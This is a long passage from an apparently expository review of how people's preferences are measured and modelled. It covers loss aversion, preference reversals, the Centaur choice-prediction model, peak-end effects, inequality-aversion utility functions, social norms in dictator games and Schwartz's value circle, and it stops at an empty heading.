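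The majority test is most reliable when one person answers many times. In a group, a minority with strong preferences can outvote a narrow majority with weak ones once noise increases. This can't explain a result as large as Kahneman and Tversky's, in which the share choosing the safer option fell from 80% to 35%. Under the softmax rule, no mixture of people who follow expected utility could go from 80% to less than about 56%. So the effect is real for some gambles, but modellers shouldn't assume it for all of them.

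The evidence on loss aversion looks firmer at first. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. A few very high estimates pull up the mean, and the median in the 2021 working-paper version was 1.69. Brown and colleagues also describe a smaller 2018 meta-analysis that reanalysed raw data from 17 articles with one common model and got 1.31.

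Most of these studies used students or other convenient volunteers. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 people in the United States, with real money at stake. They offered one group of 1,000 an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, which is a losing bet on average. Sixty per cent took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who forecast the results predicted 31% for the students and 30% for the public. After adjusting for each person's general attitude to risk, Chapman and colleagues estimate that about half of Americans are loss *tolerant*, meaning their λ is below 1.

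The representative sample took fewer risks than the students when no loss was possible, so a general taste for gambling doesn't explain the difference. The results may differ from earlier work partly because of the questions asked. A well-known Dutch study of the general population reported a median λ of 2.38, but none of the 56 lotteries it offered was a losing bet, so it could not easily detect people who would accept one.

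λ = 2 is therefore a poor default for predicting what a particular person will do, but her own λ may be informative. Loss-tolerant people in Chapman and colleagues' surveys reported more gambling and had more of their assets in shares, whereas the usual measures of risk aversion predicted little outside the survey. Individual estimates of λ were also about as stable over time as estimates of risk aversion made by the same method. Single answers are less stable. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged 0.55.

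### Preferences that depend on the question

Carelessness and changing preferences can make someone's answers vary, but neither explains why they should vary *systematically* with the method of asking. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, examined 812 estimates of prospect theory's other parameters, from 166 papers and about 52,000 people. On average, the estimates support the shapes that Tversky and Kahneman proposed. But they differ greatly between studies, and the best predictor of a study's estimates was how it elicited people's preferences. For example, estimated utility curves were flatter when people worked down a list of choices than when they faced one pair of options at a time. Imai and colleagues caution that other differences between the studies might be responsible. Known features of the studies explained about half of the variation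 in the curvature of utility and only a fifth of the variation in how people weight probabilities.

Controlled experiments show the same dependence more directly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic demonstration in 1971. It used pairs of bets like this one:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $1.50

Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first, safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the second. Of the 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 made this *preference reversal* every time they chose the safer bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear by paying people according to their answers, but it persisted. Slovic and others proposed that people set a price by starting from the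 amount they could win and adjusting too little for the odds, but give more weight to the probability of winning when they choose.

Adding an option can also change how people rank the others. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992), people could have $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When others were also offered a second, less attractive pen, hardly anyone chose it, but the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46%. Psychologists call the unattractive option a *decoy*. Under the softmax rule, adding an option can only lower the shares of the others, so no set of fixed utilities can produce this result. The elegant pen's utility would have to depend on the other options. Decoys are less powerful than textbooks suggest, however. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the effect is strong when options are described by numbers, such as a price and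 a quality score, but mostly disappears when people see pictures or try the products.

Findings like these led Slovic and other psychologists to conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already have. If Dana has never thought about what a promise to help with a move is worth, she may have no figure in mind until a researcher asks for one. Her answer will then depend on which considerations the question brings to mind first.

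*Query theory* makes this idea more specific. According to the theory, people make a choice by looking for reasons for one option and then the other, and the first search turns up more reasons because it interferes with the second. Wording affects the choice by influencing which search comes first. The theory therefore predicts that changing the order will weaken the effect of wording, and *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) supports this prediction. Changing the order cut the effect of wording on choices from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39, with each figure based on about 1,700 people. The remaining effect is still considerable, so the order of reasons is at most part of the explanation.

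Some researchers doubt that people's odd answers reveal preferences at all. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Oprea removed the risk from gambles but left them just as laborious to evaluate. People's valuations showed much the same distortions as with real risk, which suggests that "probability weighting" may be partly a response to difficult arithmetic. Critics have since objected that many participants misunderstood the task.

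The preferences people construct are not entirely arbitrary. Nobody constructs a preference for losing $100 over winning it, and people give steadier answers about familiar things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-step model of decisions fits the idea of constructed preferences, but it would help predict choices only if people's standards are steadier than the preferences built from them, and if people combine those standards in a regular way. The gambling experiments test neither condition.

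### Theories of choice found by machine

Psychologists proposed most of these theories after looking at a few dozen carefully chosen gambles. For a 2021 article in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any previous study, and used neural networks to search for the formula that best predicted how often people chose each option. Some networks could vary only the shape of the utility function, as in expected utility. Others could also vary a weighting function, as in prospect theory. The least constrained networks could use any information about the two gambles in any way.

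The networks built around a theory predicted best when trained on a small part of the data, since they had less to learn, but the free network predicted best when trained on all of it. A large part of its advantage came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it was paired with, which both classical theories rule out. Peterson and colleagues then built an interpretable model with two utility functions, two weighting functions, and a network that sets how they are mixed for each pair of gambles. This model predicted nearly as well as the free network. On this evidence, people don't use one fixed utility function even in a task as narrow as choosing between two gambles.

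Tobias Thomas and colleagues challenged part of this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They noticed that Peterson's online participants often failed to choose the better gamble even when it was at least as good as the other in every respect, and that in these cases their choices were closer to an even split than those of people in a laboratory. A model trained on laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once Thomas and colleagues added random error to it. Some of what the networks learned may therefore have been participants' inattention, which more data of the same kind would not have revealed.

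In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in many kinds of experiment, not only gambles. They converted 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into text and trained Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next response. They then tested it on participants it had not seen, scoring each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised psychological models 0.56, and Llama without the training 0.58. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur also predicted responses better than the other models when the experimenters changed the cover story of a task, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets.

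Several groups have disputed the claim that Centaur captures human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an order to pick a particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers people had given under the original instructions, so it may rely more on statistical regularities in the transcripts than on understanding the task. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's behaviour departs from people's when it generates a whole series of choices without a real person's earlier choices to go on.

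These objections matter less to someone who only wants predictions for people like those in the experiments. But even perfect predictions would not settle what a person wants. Centaur has no separate components for a utility function and a planner, so when it predicts that someone will price the second of Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets higher, the prediction doesn't show whether she likes that bet better or has made a mistake in pricing it.

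### Wanting and enjoying

The Allais choices and preference reversals concern whether people choose consistently, but a perfectly consistent person could still choose things that make her miserable. To separate these issues, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two meanings of utility in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which economists infer from behaviour. *Experienced utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is while it lasts, which is closer to what Bentham meant. Researchers can measure experienced utility by asking people how they feel from moment to moment and adding up the answers over time. If a patient rates her pain at 4 out of 10 for ten minutes, the total is 40, and another five minutes at 2 would bring it to 50.

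People don't remember experiences this way. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that was often painful at the time. The patients' later judgments of the total pain depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, a pattern called the *peak-end rule*. The length of the procedure made almost no difference, although some procedures took many times as long as others.

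The rule implies that adding mild pain to the end of an experience should improve the memory of it, even though it increases the total pain. Kahneman and colleagues tested this in 1993 with cold water. Thirty-two people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one despite the extra pain, apparently because they remembered it as better.

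Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tried the same thing on patients in 2003. They randomly assigned 682 people to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. The second group rated the whole experience as less unpleasant (4.4 versus 4.9 out of 10). They were also somewhat more likely to return for another examination in the following years, though this difference was only just statistically significant after adjusting for other differences. Both effects were small.

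A defender of choice as a guide to welfare could reply that people live with their memories for years, and that a better memory of a colonoscopy may be worth a few minutes of discomfort, especially if it brings the patient back for an examination that could save her life. This defence is less plausible for the people who held their hands in cold water, because they had nothing to gain from the extra 30 seconds. Most would probably have chosen the shorter trial if someone had described the two accurately.

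Outside the laboratory, people face choices that involve more than pleasure and pain. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices and asked which option they thought would make them happier and which they would choose. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with reasonable hours and 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and 6 hours of sleep. In 83% of cases, people said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier.

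The disagreements were systematic, with more people choosing the option with more money than expecting it to make them happier. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after accounting for expected happiness. In a 2014 study of a real decision, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The hospitals' features carried different weights in the students' rankings than in their expected happiness.

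Expected happiness thus predicts choice well but imperfectly. The 17% of cases in the first study where the two differed might be errors, or they might show that people reasonably want things other than their own happiness. If Dana gave up the $200 to keep her promise and was less happy for it, few people would call that a mistake. The surveys compare choice with *predicted* happiness, so they don't test whether people predict correctly. Because the same people answered both questions, some may have made their answers match.

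*Self-determination theory*, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, explains well-being by people's needs instead of their wants. It holds that everyone needs autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (feeling close to others), and does worse without them. In a 2015 study of 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, Beiwen Chen and colleagues found that people who reported having these needs met also reported greater well-being. This held in all four countries, regardless of how much people said they wanted the needs met. If the theory is right, a model that learns only what Dana wants could leave out something she needs. The study doesn't fully support the theory, though, because it used questionnaires filled in at one time, and people in a good mood may rate both their autonomy and their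 lives more highly.

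## How much do people care about what others get?

The gambles in the last section affected only the person choosing. Dana's choice also affects her friend, who may have to move house without help. Economists use the term *social preferences* for the weights a person puts on other people's outcomes and on gaps between their own outcomes and those of others.

Researchers have mostly measured how much people care about what others get with two games. In the *dictator game*, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about their own money would pass nothing. But *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that usually more than 60% of dictators give something, and that the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Misunderstanding the game doesn't explain this. *From outcome-based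 to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who all knew which choice would earn them the most, and who still gave away 31% on average. In the *ultimatum game*, the recipient can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Recipients often reject low offers, even though this costs them money.

The simplest way to bring other people into a utility function is to add their payoffs, multiplied by a weight. A positive weight can explain gifts, and a negative one can explain why people reject offers in the ultimatum game. But in 1998 David Levine showed that if people were as spiteful as these rejections implied, proposers would have made much larger offers than they did.

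### The Fehr–Schmidt function

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed that people care about the gap between their own payoff and the other person's. For two people, their function is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where x is one's own payoff and y is the other person's. The first max term is the amount by which one is behind, and the second is the amount by which one is ahead. At most one of them is above zero. The weight α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the softmax rule.) Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. With a β above 1, a person would throw money away just to narrow a gap in their own favour.

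Suppose someone can choose between getting 6 while another person gets 2, and both getting 5. The first option is worth 6 − 4β to her and the second is worth 5, so she will choose the equal split if β is above 0.25. The other weight, α, explains why people reject low offers. If a proposer offers her 2 out of 10 and keeps 8, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting is worth 0, so she will reject if α is above one third.

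The function predicts behaviour less well in the dictator game. Once a dictator has half the money, each further dollar she keeps widens the gap by two dollars, so it changes her utility by 1 − 2β. The function therefore predicts that she will keep everything if β is below 0.5 and split the money equally if it is above, but people often give an amount in between.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The average weight was 0.467 for being behind (with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642) and 0.331 for being ahead (between 0.266 and 0.396). A person with these weights would choose 5 each over 6 for herself and 2 for the other person, but she would give nothing in a dictator game.

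The averages are in the order that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but this result isn't reliable. The weight on being behind was larger in only 57 of the 140 cases where a study estimated both weights. When Nunnari and Pozzi adjusted for possible publication bias, the order reversed, with averages of 0.340 for being behind and 0.400 for being ahead. Games of strategy also give higher values of α and lower values of β than individual decisions do. One possible reason is that a recipient who rejects an offer may resent the person who made it as well as dislike the gap, and the estimate of α combines both.

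### Two rival functions

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed in 2000 that people care about their own payoff and their *share* of the total, and that for a given payoff they like an equal share best. Their predictions can differ from Fehr and Schmidt's when there are more than two people. Suppose Ruth gets 5 either way and chooses whether two other people get 5 each or one gets 9 and the other 1. Her share is a third in both cases, so Bolton and Ockenfels predict that she won't care which she chooses. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, she compares herself with each person separately, so she will prefer 5 each.

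Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a weighted average in 2002:

U = (1 − w)·x + w·y

The weight w can take one value when a person is ahead and another when she is behind. The Fehr–Schmidt function for two people can be written this way, with w equal to β when she is ahead and −α when she is behind. The disagreement is therefore mainly about people who are behind. Charness and Rabin thought w is usually positive even then, though smaller. Suppose Ruth gets 5 and can choose, at no cost to herself, whether another person gets 5 or 8. Charness and Rabin predict that she will choose 8, while the other two theories predict 5.

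In Charness and Rabin's own experiments, 97% of choices were consistent with positive weights of this kind and 75% with inequality aversion. The weights can be close to zero, so the theory fits selfish choices as well as generous ones, which makes the 97% less impressive. In 2004, Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel compared the theories more directly, using choices designed to distinguish between them. The best fit was a mixture of selfishness, concern for the total and concern for whoever gets least. The Fehr–Schmidt function did better than Bolton and Ockenfels's, but only because it often favoured the person with least.

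People also differ in how they weigh others' payoffs against their own. In a dictator game, James Andreoni and John Miller varied how much the recipient got for each dollar the dictator gave up, from 25 cents to four dollars. They found that 23% of dictators were perfectly selfish, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% gave only when the recipient gained more than the dictator lost. The other 57% fell in between. Fehr and Charness (2025) likewise conclude in *Social Preferences*, a review of the wider literature, that purely self-interested people are a minority.

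### A search through 526 functions

Most researchers have compared a few functions on a few hand-picked choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested many more of both. In their version of the dictator game, a chooser picks one of two options, each of which gives between 1 and 5 points to the chooser and between 1 and 5 to another player. A computer drew the four numbers at random, giving 625 possible games. This variety helps separate generosity from dislike of inequality, which are hard to tell apart in an ordinary dictator game because a small gift always narrows the gap between the players.

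The players were 73 undergraduates, who took part online for course credit in groups of four to eight. They alternated between making choices and predicting each other's, played with the same partners repeatedly, and had eight seconds for each of about 120 answers.

Stanley and colleagues built 526 candidate functions by switching 17 features on or off, such as a separate weight for being ahead. They fitted each function to every student's answers and ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The winner has seven parameters:

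U(A) = s·(x_A − x_B)^γ₁ + o·(y_A − y_B)^γ₂ − α·max(y_A − x_A, 0)^γ₃ − β·max(x_A − y_A, 0)^γ₃

A is the option in question and B is the alternative. A negative difference presumably keeps its sign when raised to a power. The table gives the average values for the students' choices, and for what they expected of others before seeing them choose.

| Parameter | Choices | Expectations of others |
|---|---|---|
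| Own payoff (s) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's payoff (o) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Being behind (α) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Being ahead (β) | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Exponent on own payoff (γ₁) | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Exponent on other's payoff (γ₂) | 1.34 | 0.85 |
| Exponent on the gap (γ₃) | 1.38 | 0.94 |

The students minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed and of what the students expected of each other. The last two exponents are above 1, so doubling a gap more than doubled its effect. Suppose a student with the average values must choose between getting 5 points while the other player gets 2 and both getting 4. The formula gives her a 51% chance of choosing the equal option. Nunnari and Pozzi's averages also make this choice almost a tie, with utilities of 4.01 for the unequal option and 4 for the equal one.

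In a separate experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer-controlled characters with fixed motives, such as selfishness or a wish to do better than others. Stanley and colleagues tested a model in which people place others on continuous scales of self-interest and altruism. They compared it with more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few types. The continuous model had a lower error score (5,811) than the best type-based model (about 8,470). So people seem to think of motives as matters of degree, at least when they can watch someone choose many times.

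Most of the choosers in a study by Stanley and colleagues, who were students, cared much more about their own points than about a stranger's, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Stanley and colleagues report that choosers weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other player's. This figure is based on only 30 people and leaves out the third of choosers who put a negative weight on the other's payoff and the 11% who put a negative weight on their own. It is also an average of ratios, so a few people who gave the other player's payoff a tiny weight can raise it a lot. For the same 30 people, the weight on their own payoff averaged 75.5% of the two weights combined, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one.

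The finding about being ahead and behind is also uncertain, because changes in some weights can offset changes in others. If all the exponents were 1, one could raise the weight on being ahead, lower the weight on being behind by the same amount, and cancel the effect exactly by adjusting the weights on the two payoffs. The data can separate the weights only through the exponents, and the team's method recovered two of the three exponents worse than any other parameter in simulated data. When the team tried a version without exponents, whether being ahead or being behind seemed to matter more depended, as one would expect, on how much self-interest and altruism they assumed.

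A more basic problem is that the ranking undercounts fitted parameters. Each student had a separate set of weights, so the winning function used at least 7 × 73 = 511 fitted numbers, but the penalty covered only seven. If it covers all 511, the winner's score worsens from 5,113 to about 9,570. The best score, about 7,150, then belongs to a function with no term for inequality. Its two parameters are a weight on the other's payoff and an exponent. A more lenient criterion that the team also reports would favour four parameters, with a single weight for both kinds of gap. The same undercounting affects the low ranks of the older functions (268th for Charness–Rabin, 292nd for Fehr–Schmidt and 454th for Bolton–Ockenfels), so they aren't good evidence against those theories.

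Even a perfect analysis of this experiment could support only narrow conclusions. The participants were undergraduates, so it can't show how the weights vary with age, income or culture. They played for points rather than money, so some of the apparent spite may have been ordinary competitiveness, and some of the self-sacrifice may have been haste. Students who expected to meet a partner again also had a reason to be generous even if they didn't care about her. Nobody could lose anything, which probably matters. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) combined 33 studies and found that dictators leave recipients more when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain.

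The weight people give to what others get in games only weakly predicts how they behave elsewhere. The meta-analysis *Do Risk, Time and Social Preferences Predict Sustainable Behavior?* (2026) found a modest relationship between the preferences people show in experiments and how they treat the environment. The relationship was stronger when the experiment involved real-world effects or took place outside the laboratory.

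### Giving when one could take

All the functions so far are *outcome-based*, meaning they depend only on who ends up with what. List tested this assumption by changing the dictators' options. He gave each player $5 and each dictator another $5, which the dictator could share. Some dictators could also take money from the other player.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something |
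|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% |

An outcome-based function can't explain the first two rows. A dictator who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should still prefer it when she could also take $1. She might take the dollar instead, but she shouldn't switch to giving nothing. Only about 20% took the dollar, so at least 51% should still have given. The two rows come from different, small groups of people, but later experiments found the same thing. In a 2013 replication by Alexander Cappelen and others, the share who gave fell from 74% to 34%.

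List argues that people infer from their options which norm applies. When dictators can only give, giving nothing is the most selfish thing they can do, and an experimenter who has just handed them money seems to be inviting them to share it. When they can also take, giving nothing looks like a reasonable compromise. In the last row, where everyone had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took.

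Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, suspected that the dictator game is so unlike ordinary life that people have to guess what the experimenter expects. They ran it with 144 dictators in the Czech Republic. In the usual version, allowing dictators to take money cut the share who gave from 64% to 42%. When recipients could decide whether to enter the game, which is more like asking for help, the same change cut the share only from 50% to 43%. But the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so it is too early to say that the second version gives a steadier measure of altruism.

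In a 2006 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, some dictators gave up $1 to leave the game before playing. Leaving gave the recipient nothing, so staying and keeping everything would have left the dictator $1 better off and the recipient no worse off. This choice also gives the dictator higher utility than leaving under the Fehr–Schmidt function for any β below 1. These people apparently wanted to avoid both sharing and refusing to share.

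### Measuring a norm

An appeal to norms explains nothing if the researcher infers the norm from the behaviour. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found a way round this in 2013. They showed people the actions open to a dictator and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each one was. People earned money if their rating matched the most common one, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed and not their own opinion. Krupka and Weber then added the ratings to the utility function:

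U(a) = v(money from a) + γ·N(a)

N(a) is the appropriateness of action a, which is the same for everyone, and γ is how much a particular person cares about appropriateness. The example below uses List's game with invented ratings, for someone who values money dollar for dollar and has a γ of 2.

| Action | Dictator's money | Rating if she can only give | Utility | Rating if she can also take | Utility |
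|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | $7.50 | 0.9 | **9.3** | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| Give nothing | $10 | −0.8 | 8.4 | −0.1 | **9.8** |
| Take $1 | $11 | – | – | −0.9 | 9.2 |

She gives $2.50 when she can only give, and nothing when she can also take, although her tastes haven't changed. The real ratings followed this pattern. People thought giving nothing was far less appropriate in the standard game than in the game with taking. They also thought leaving the game was much less inappropriate than staying and keeping the money, which fits the behaviour of people who paid to leave.

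Other researchers have measured γ separately. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov had people steer a figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. Waiting at a light cost them money, and only the rule stopped them from walking on. Those who waited longer also gave more in the dictator game and contributed more in a game where players pay into a common fund.

Krupka and Weber reported that dictators left recipients more when the money started out with the recipient and the dictator could take it, even though the possible final amounts were the same. Capraro and colleagues list four other studies that did not replicate this. The options available to dictators seem to affect their choices more reliably than whether the experimenter calls those options giving or taking.

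### Different words for the same payoffs

Morally loaded words have clearer effects. In one game, a person chooses between an option that gives three people equal amounts and one that gives them more in total but unequally. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters called it "more generous", and more chose the equal option when it was called "more fair". In the ultimatum game, recipients were more willing to turn down an offer when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Recipients seem to know that wording matters. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which recipients could choose the instructions that dictators would read, and a significant proportion chose a version likely to earn them more.

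Lying raises the same difficulty. In a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, people could earn more by lying to another player about which of two options paid that player better. Many told the truth. When Gneezy offered the same two pairs of payoffs without a message, people chose differently, so they must have cared about the lie itself. An outcome-based model would therefore miss part of what Dana did. If her friend never finds out, Dana earns $200 from the shift and the friend loses a helper whether Dana claims to be ill or admits that she would rather work.

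Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility should depend on how people describe an action as well as on what it leads to, an approach they call *language-based preferences*. It also covers the gambling experiments, since people choose differently depending on whether a doctor describes the same treatment in terms of survival or deaths. But it is more of a framework than a theory, because it allows "Dana cancelled" and "Dana broke her promise" to have different utilities without specifying how different, or which description Dana will have in mind when she decides.

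### Adding terms

Economists can reply that this refutes only utility functions with too few terms, and they have added many. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* (Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad, 2007) represents intentions with a number for a person's emotional state. The number is positive when she feels grateful to someone and negative when she resents them, and it changes how much she values that person's payoff.

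On self-image and reputation, Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim assumed in 2009 that dictators want others to think they are fair. To test this, they sometimes overrode the dictator's choice at random and gave the recipient a fixed amount close to zero. A dictator who chose that amount could hope that others would blame chance. As they predicted, many more dictators chose it than when choices were never overridden.

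Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc replaced N(a) with a person's own view of what is right. Suppose Ruth avoids veal even when it is cheaper, although she thinks everyone else approves of eating it. A personal norm can explain her choice, but Krupka and Weber's function can't. Other researchers include both kinds of norm. A function with multiple terms is also consistent with a large 2018 survey, in which eight measures of concern for others formed three almost unrelated groups (altruism, willingness to punish and dislike of inequality). Capraro and colleagues argue that no outcome-based function could produce this pattern.

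Each extra term makes the theory harder to refute. According to *Inequity aversion*, an online encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked raised this problem for the Fehr–Schmidt function, which has only two weights. Self-interest is the special case in which both are zero, so weights chosen to fit the data after seeing it will always fit at least as well as self-interest does. The problem is worse for norms, because if a researcher may choose N(a) freely for every action, the function can fit any choice, just as a utility function over whole lives can.

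The theory becomes testable again if researchers fix the extra terms before they look at the choices. They can get N(a) from one group's ratings and γ from the traffic-light task, and then predict what the players will do. But payoffs alone no longer yield a prediction, because each new situation, set of options or wording may need its own survey. This is a reasonable tradeoff for an economist who wants to predict giving. It is a bigger drawback for a model of everyday judgments, because N(a) measures what people approve of, which is one of the things such a model is supposed to predict.

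## Which basic values do people hold, and how do they relate?

If a few lasting values explained people's judgments and choices across many situations, a utility function might not need a new survey for each one. Rokeach tried to identify such values and made two lists of 18, one of *terminal* values (ends such as self-respect or pleasure) and one of *instrumental* values (ways of behaving, such as politeness or courage). People ranked each list by importance, and Rokeach thought the ranking was a central part of who a person is.

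Critics objected that some entries in Rokeach's survey, such as happiness, are feelings rather than goals, as Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. A bigger problem was that Rokeach had no theory of how the values relate to each other, so knowing that someone put obedience first gave no reason to expect her to care more or less about an exciting life.

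Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky started from Rokeach's list in the 1980s and looked for the motives behind the values on it. Schwartz reasoned that people everywhere have to meet their needs as biological organisms, coordinate with others and keep their groups going, and that basic values are goals that help them do so. In 1992 he proposed eleven basic values, but he dropped one, spirituality, because it didn't appear as a separate value in data from 20 countries.

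### Ten values in a circle

The table lists the ten values in order around Schwartz's circle, where the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. The last column shows how Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*.

| Higher-order group | Value | Goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
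| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | – |
| Shared with self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | – |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | – |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
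| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | – |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or violating norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Dependability; caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

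These divisions make 17 values. The other two are face (protecting one's public image), which falls between power and security, and humility, which falls between conformity and the self-transcendence values.

Schwartz based the order on which goals a person can pursue in a single act. Defying a boss can satisfy both self-direction and stimulation, but it goes against conformity. Values that often go together are neighbours, and values that often conflict are opposite each other. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) calls some conflicts near-universal, such as power against universalism or tradition against hedonism. People can still care about both values in a conflict and act on them at different times.

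Schwartz compares the circle of values to the range of colours, which people can divide into few or many. Finer divisions can show differences that a single score would hide. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security were more likely to expect harm from immigration, but valuing personal security did not predict this expectation.

### Scoring one person

Schwartz's first questionnaire, like Rokeach's, used abstract words, but people rated them instead of ranking them. Most researchers now use questionnaires that describe a series of people, such as someone who finds it important to care for nature. Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The longest version has 57 descriptions, and the European Social Survey uses 21.

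Some people give high ratings to almost everything. To correct for this, researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores, which is called *centring*. To calculate this average, Smallenbroek and colleagues first average the answers for each value and then average across values, so that a value with more questions doesn't count for more. For example, if Dana's ten value scores average 4.4, they subtract 4.4 from each score.

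| Value | Dana's score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| Stimulation | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Hedonism | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| Achievement | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| Power | 3.5 | −0.9 |
| Security | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | −1.4 |
| Conformity | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +1.1 |
| Universalism | 5.0 | +0.6 |

Dana's centred scores average +0.85 for the two self-transcendence values and −0.57 for the three conservation values. Another person who scored 5.5 on benevolence but averaged 5.5 overall would have a centred benevolence score of 0. Centring treats that person's high average as a habit of giving high ratings, so if they really do care more than Dana about everything, the centred scores don't show it.

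Dana's ranking is also less certain than it appears in the table. Researchers measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to different questions about the same value agree more closely. In Schwartz and colleagues' samples, alpha for the ten values ranged from 0.66 for achievement to 0.83 for tradition. Achievement scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the typical error in one person's score is about 0.9 × √(1 − 0.66), or half a point. Dana's benevolence score is only half a point above her achievement score, so she might not care more about benevolence than achievement.

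Shorter questionnaires are less reliable. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* reports alphas of 0.60 to 0.74 for the 21-question version. Schwartz replies that he deliberately chose varied questions to cover broad values, and that varied questions correlate less with each other. This is a good defence of the questions, but it doesn't make one person's score more precise. The 19 narrower values were partly meant to solve this problem, since questions about a narrow goal can be more alike.

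### Testing the circle

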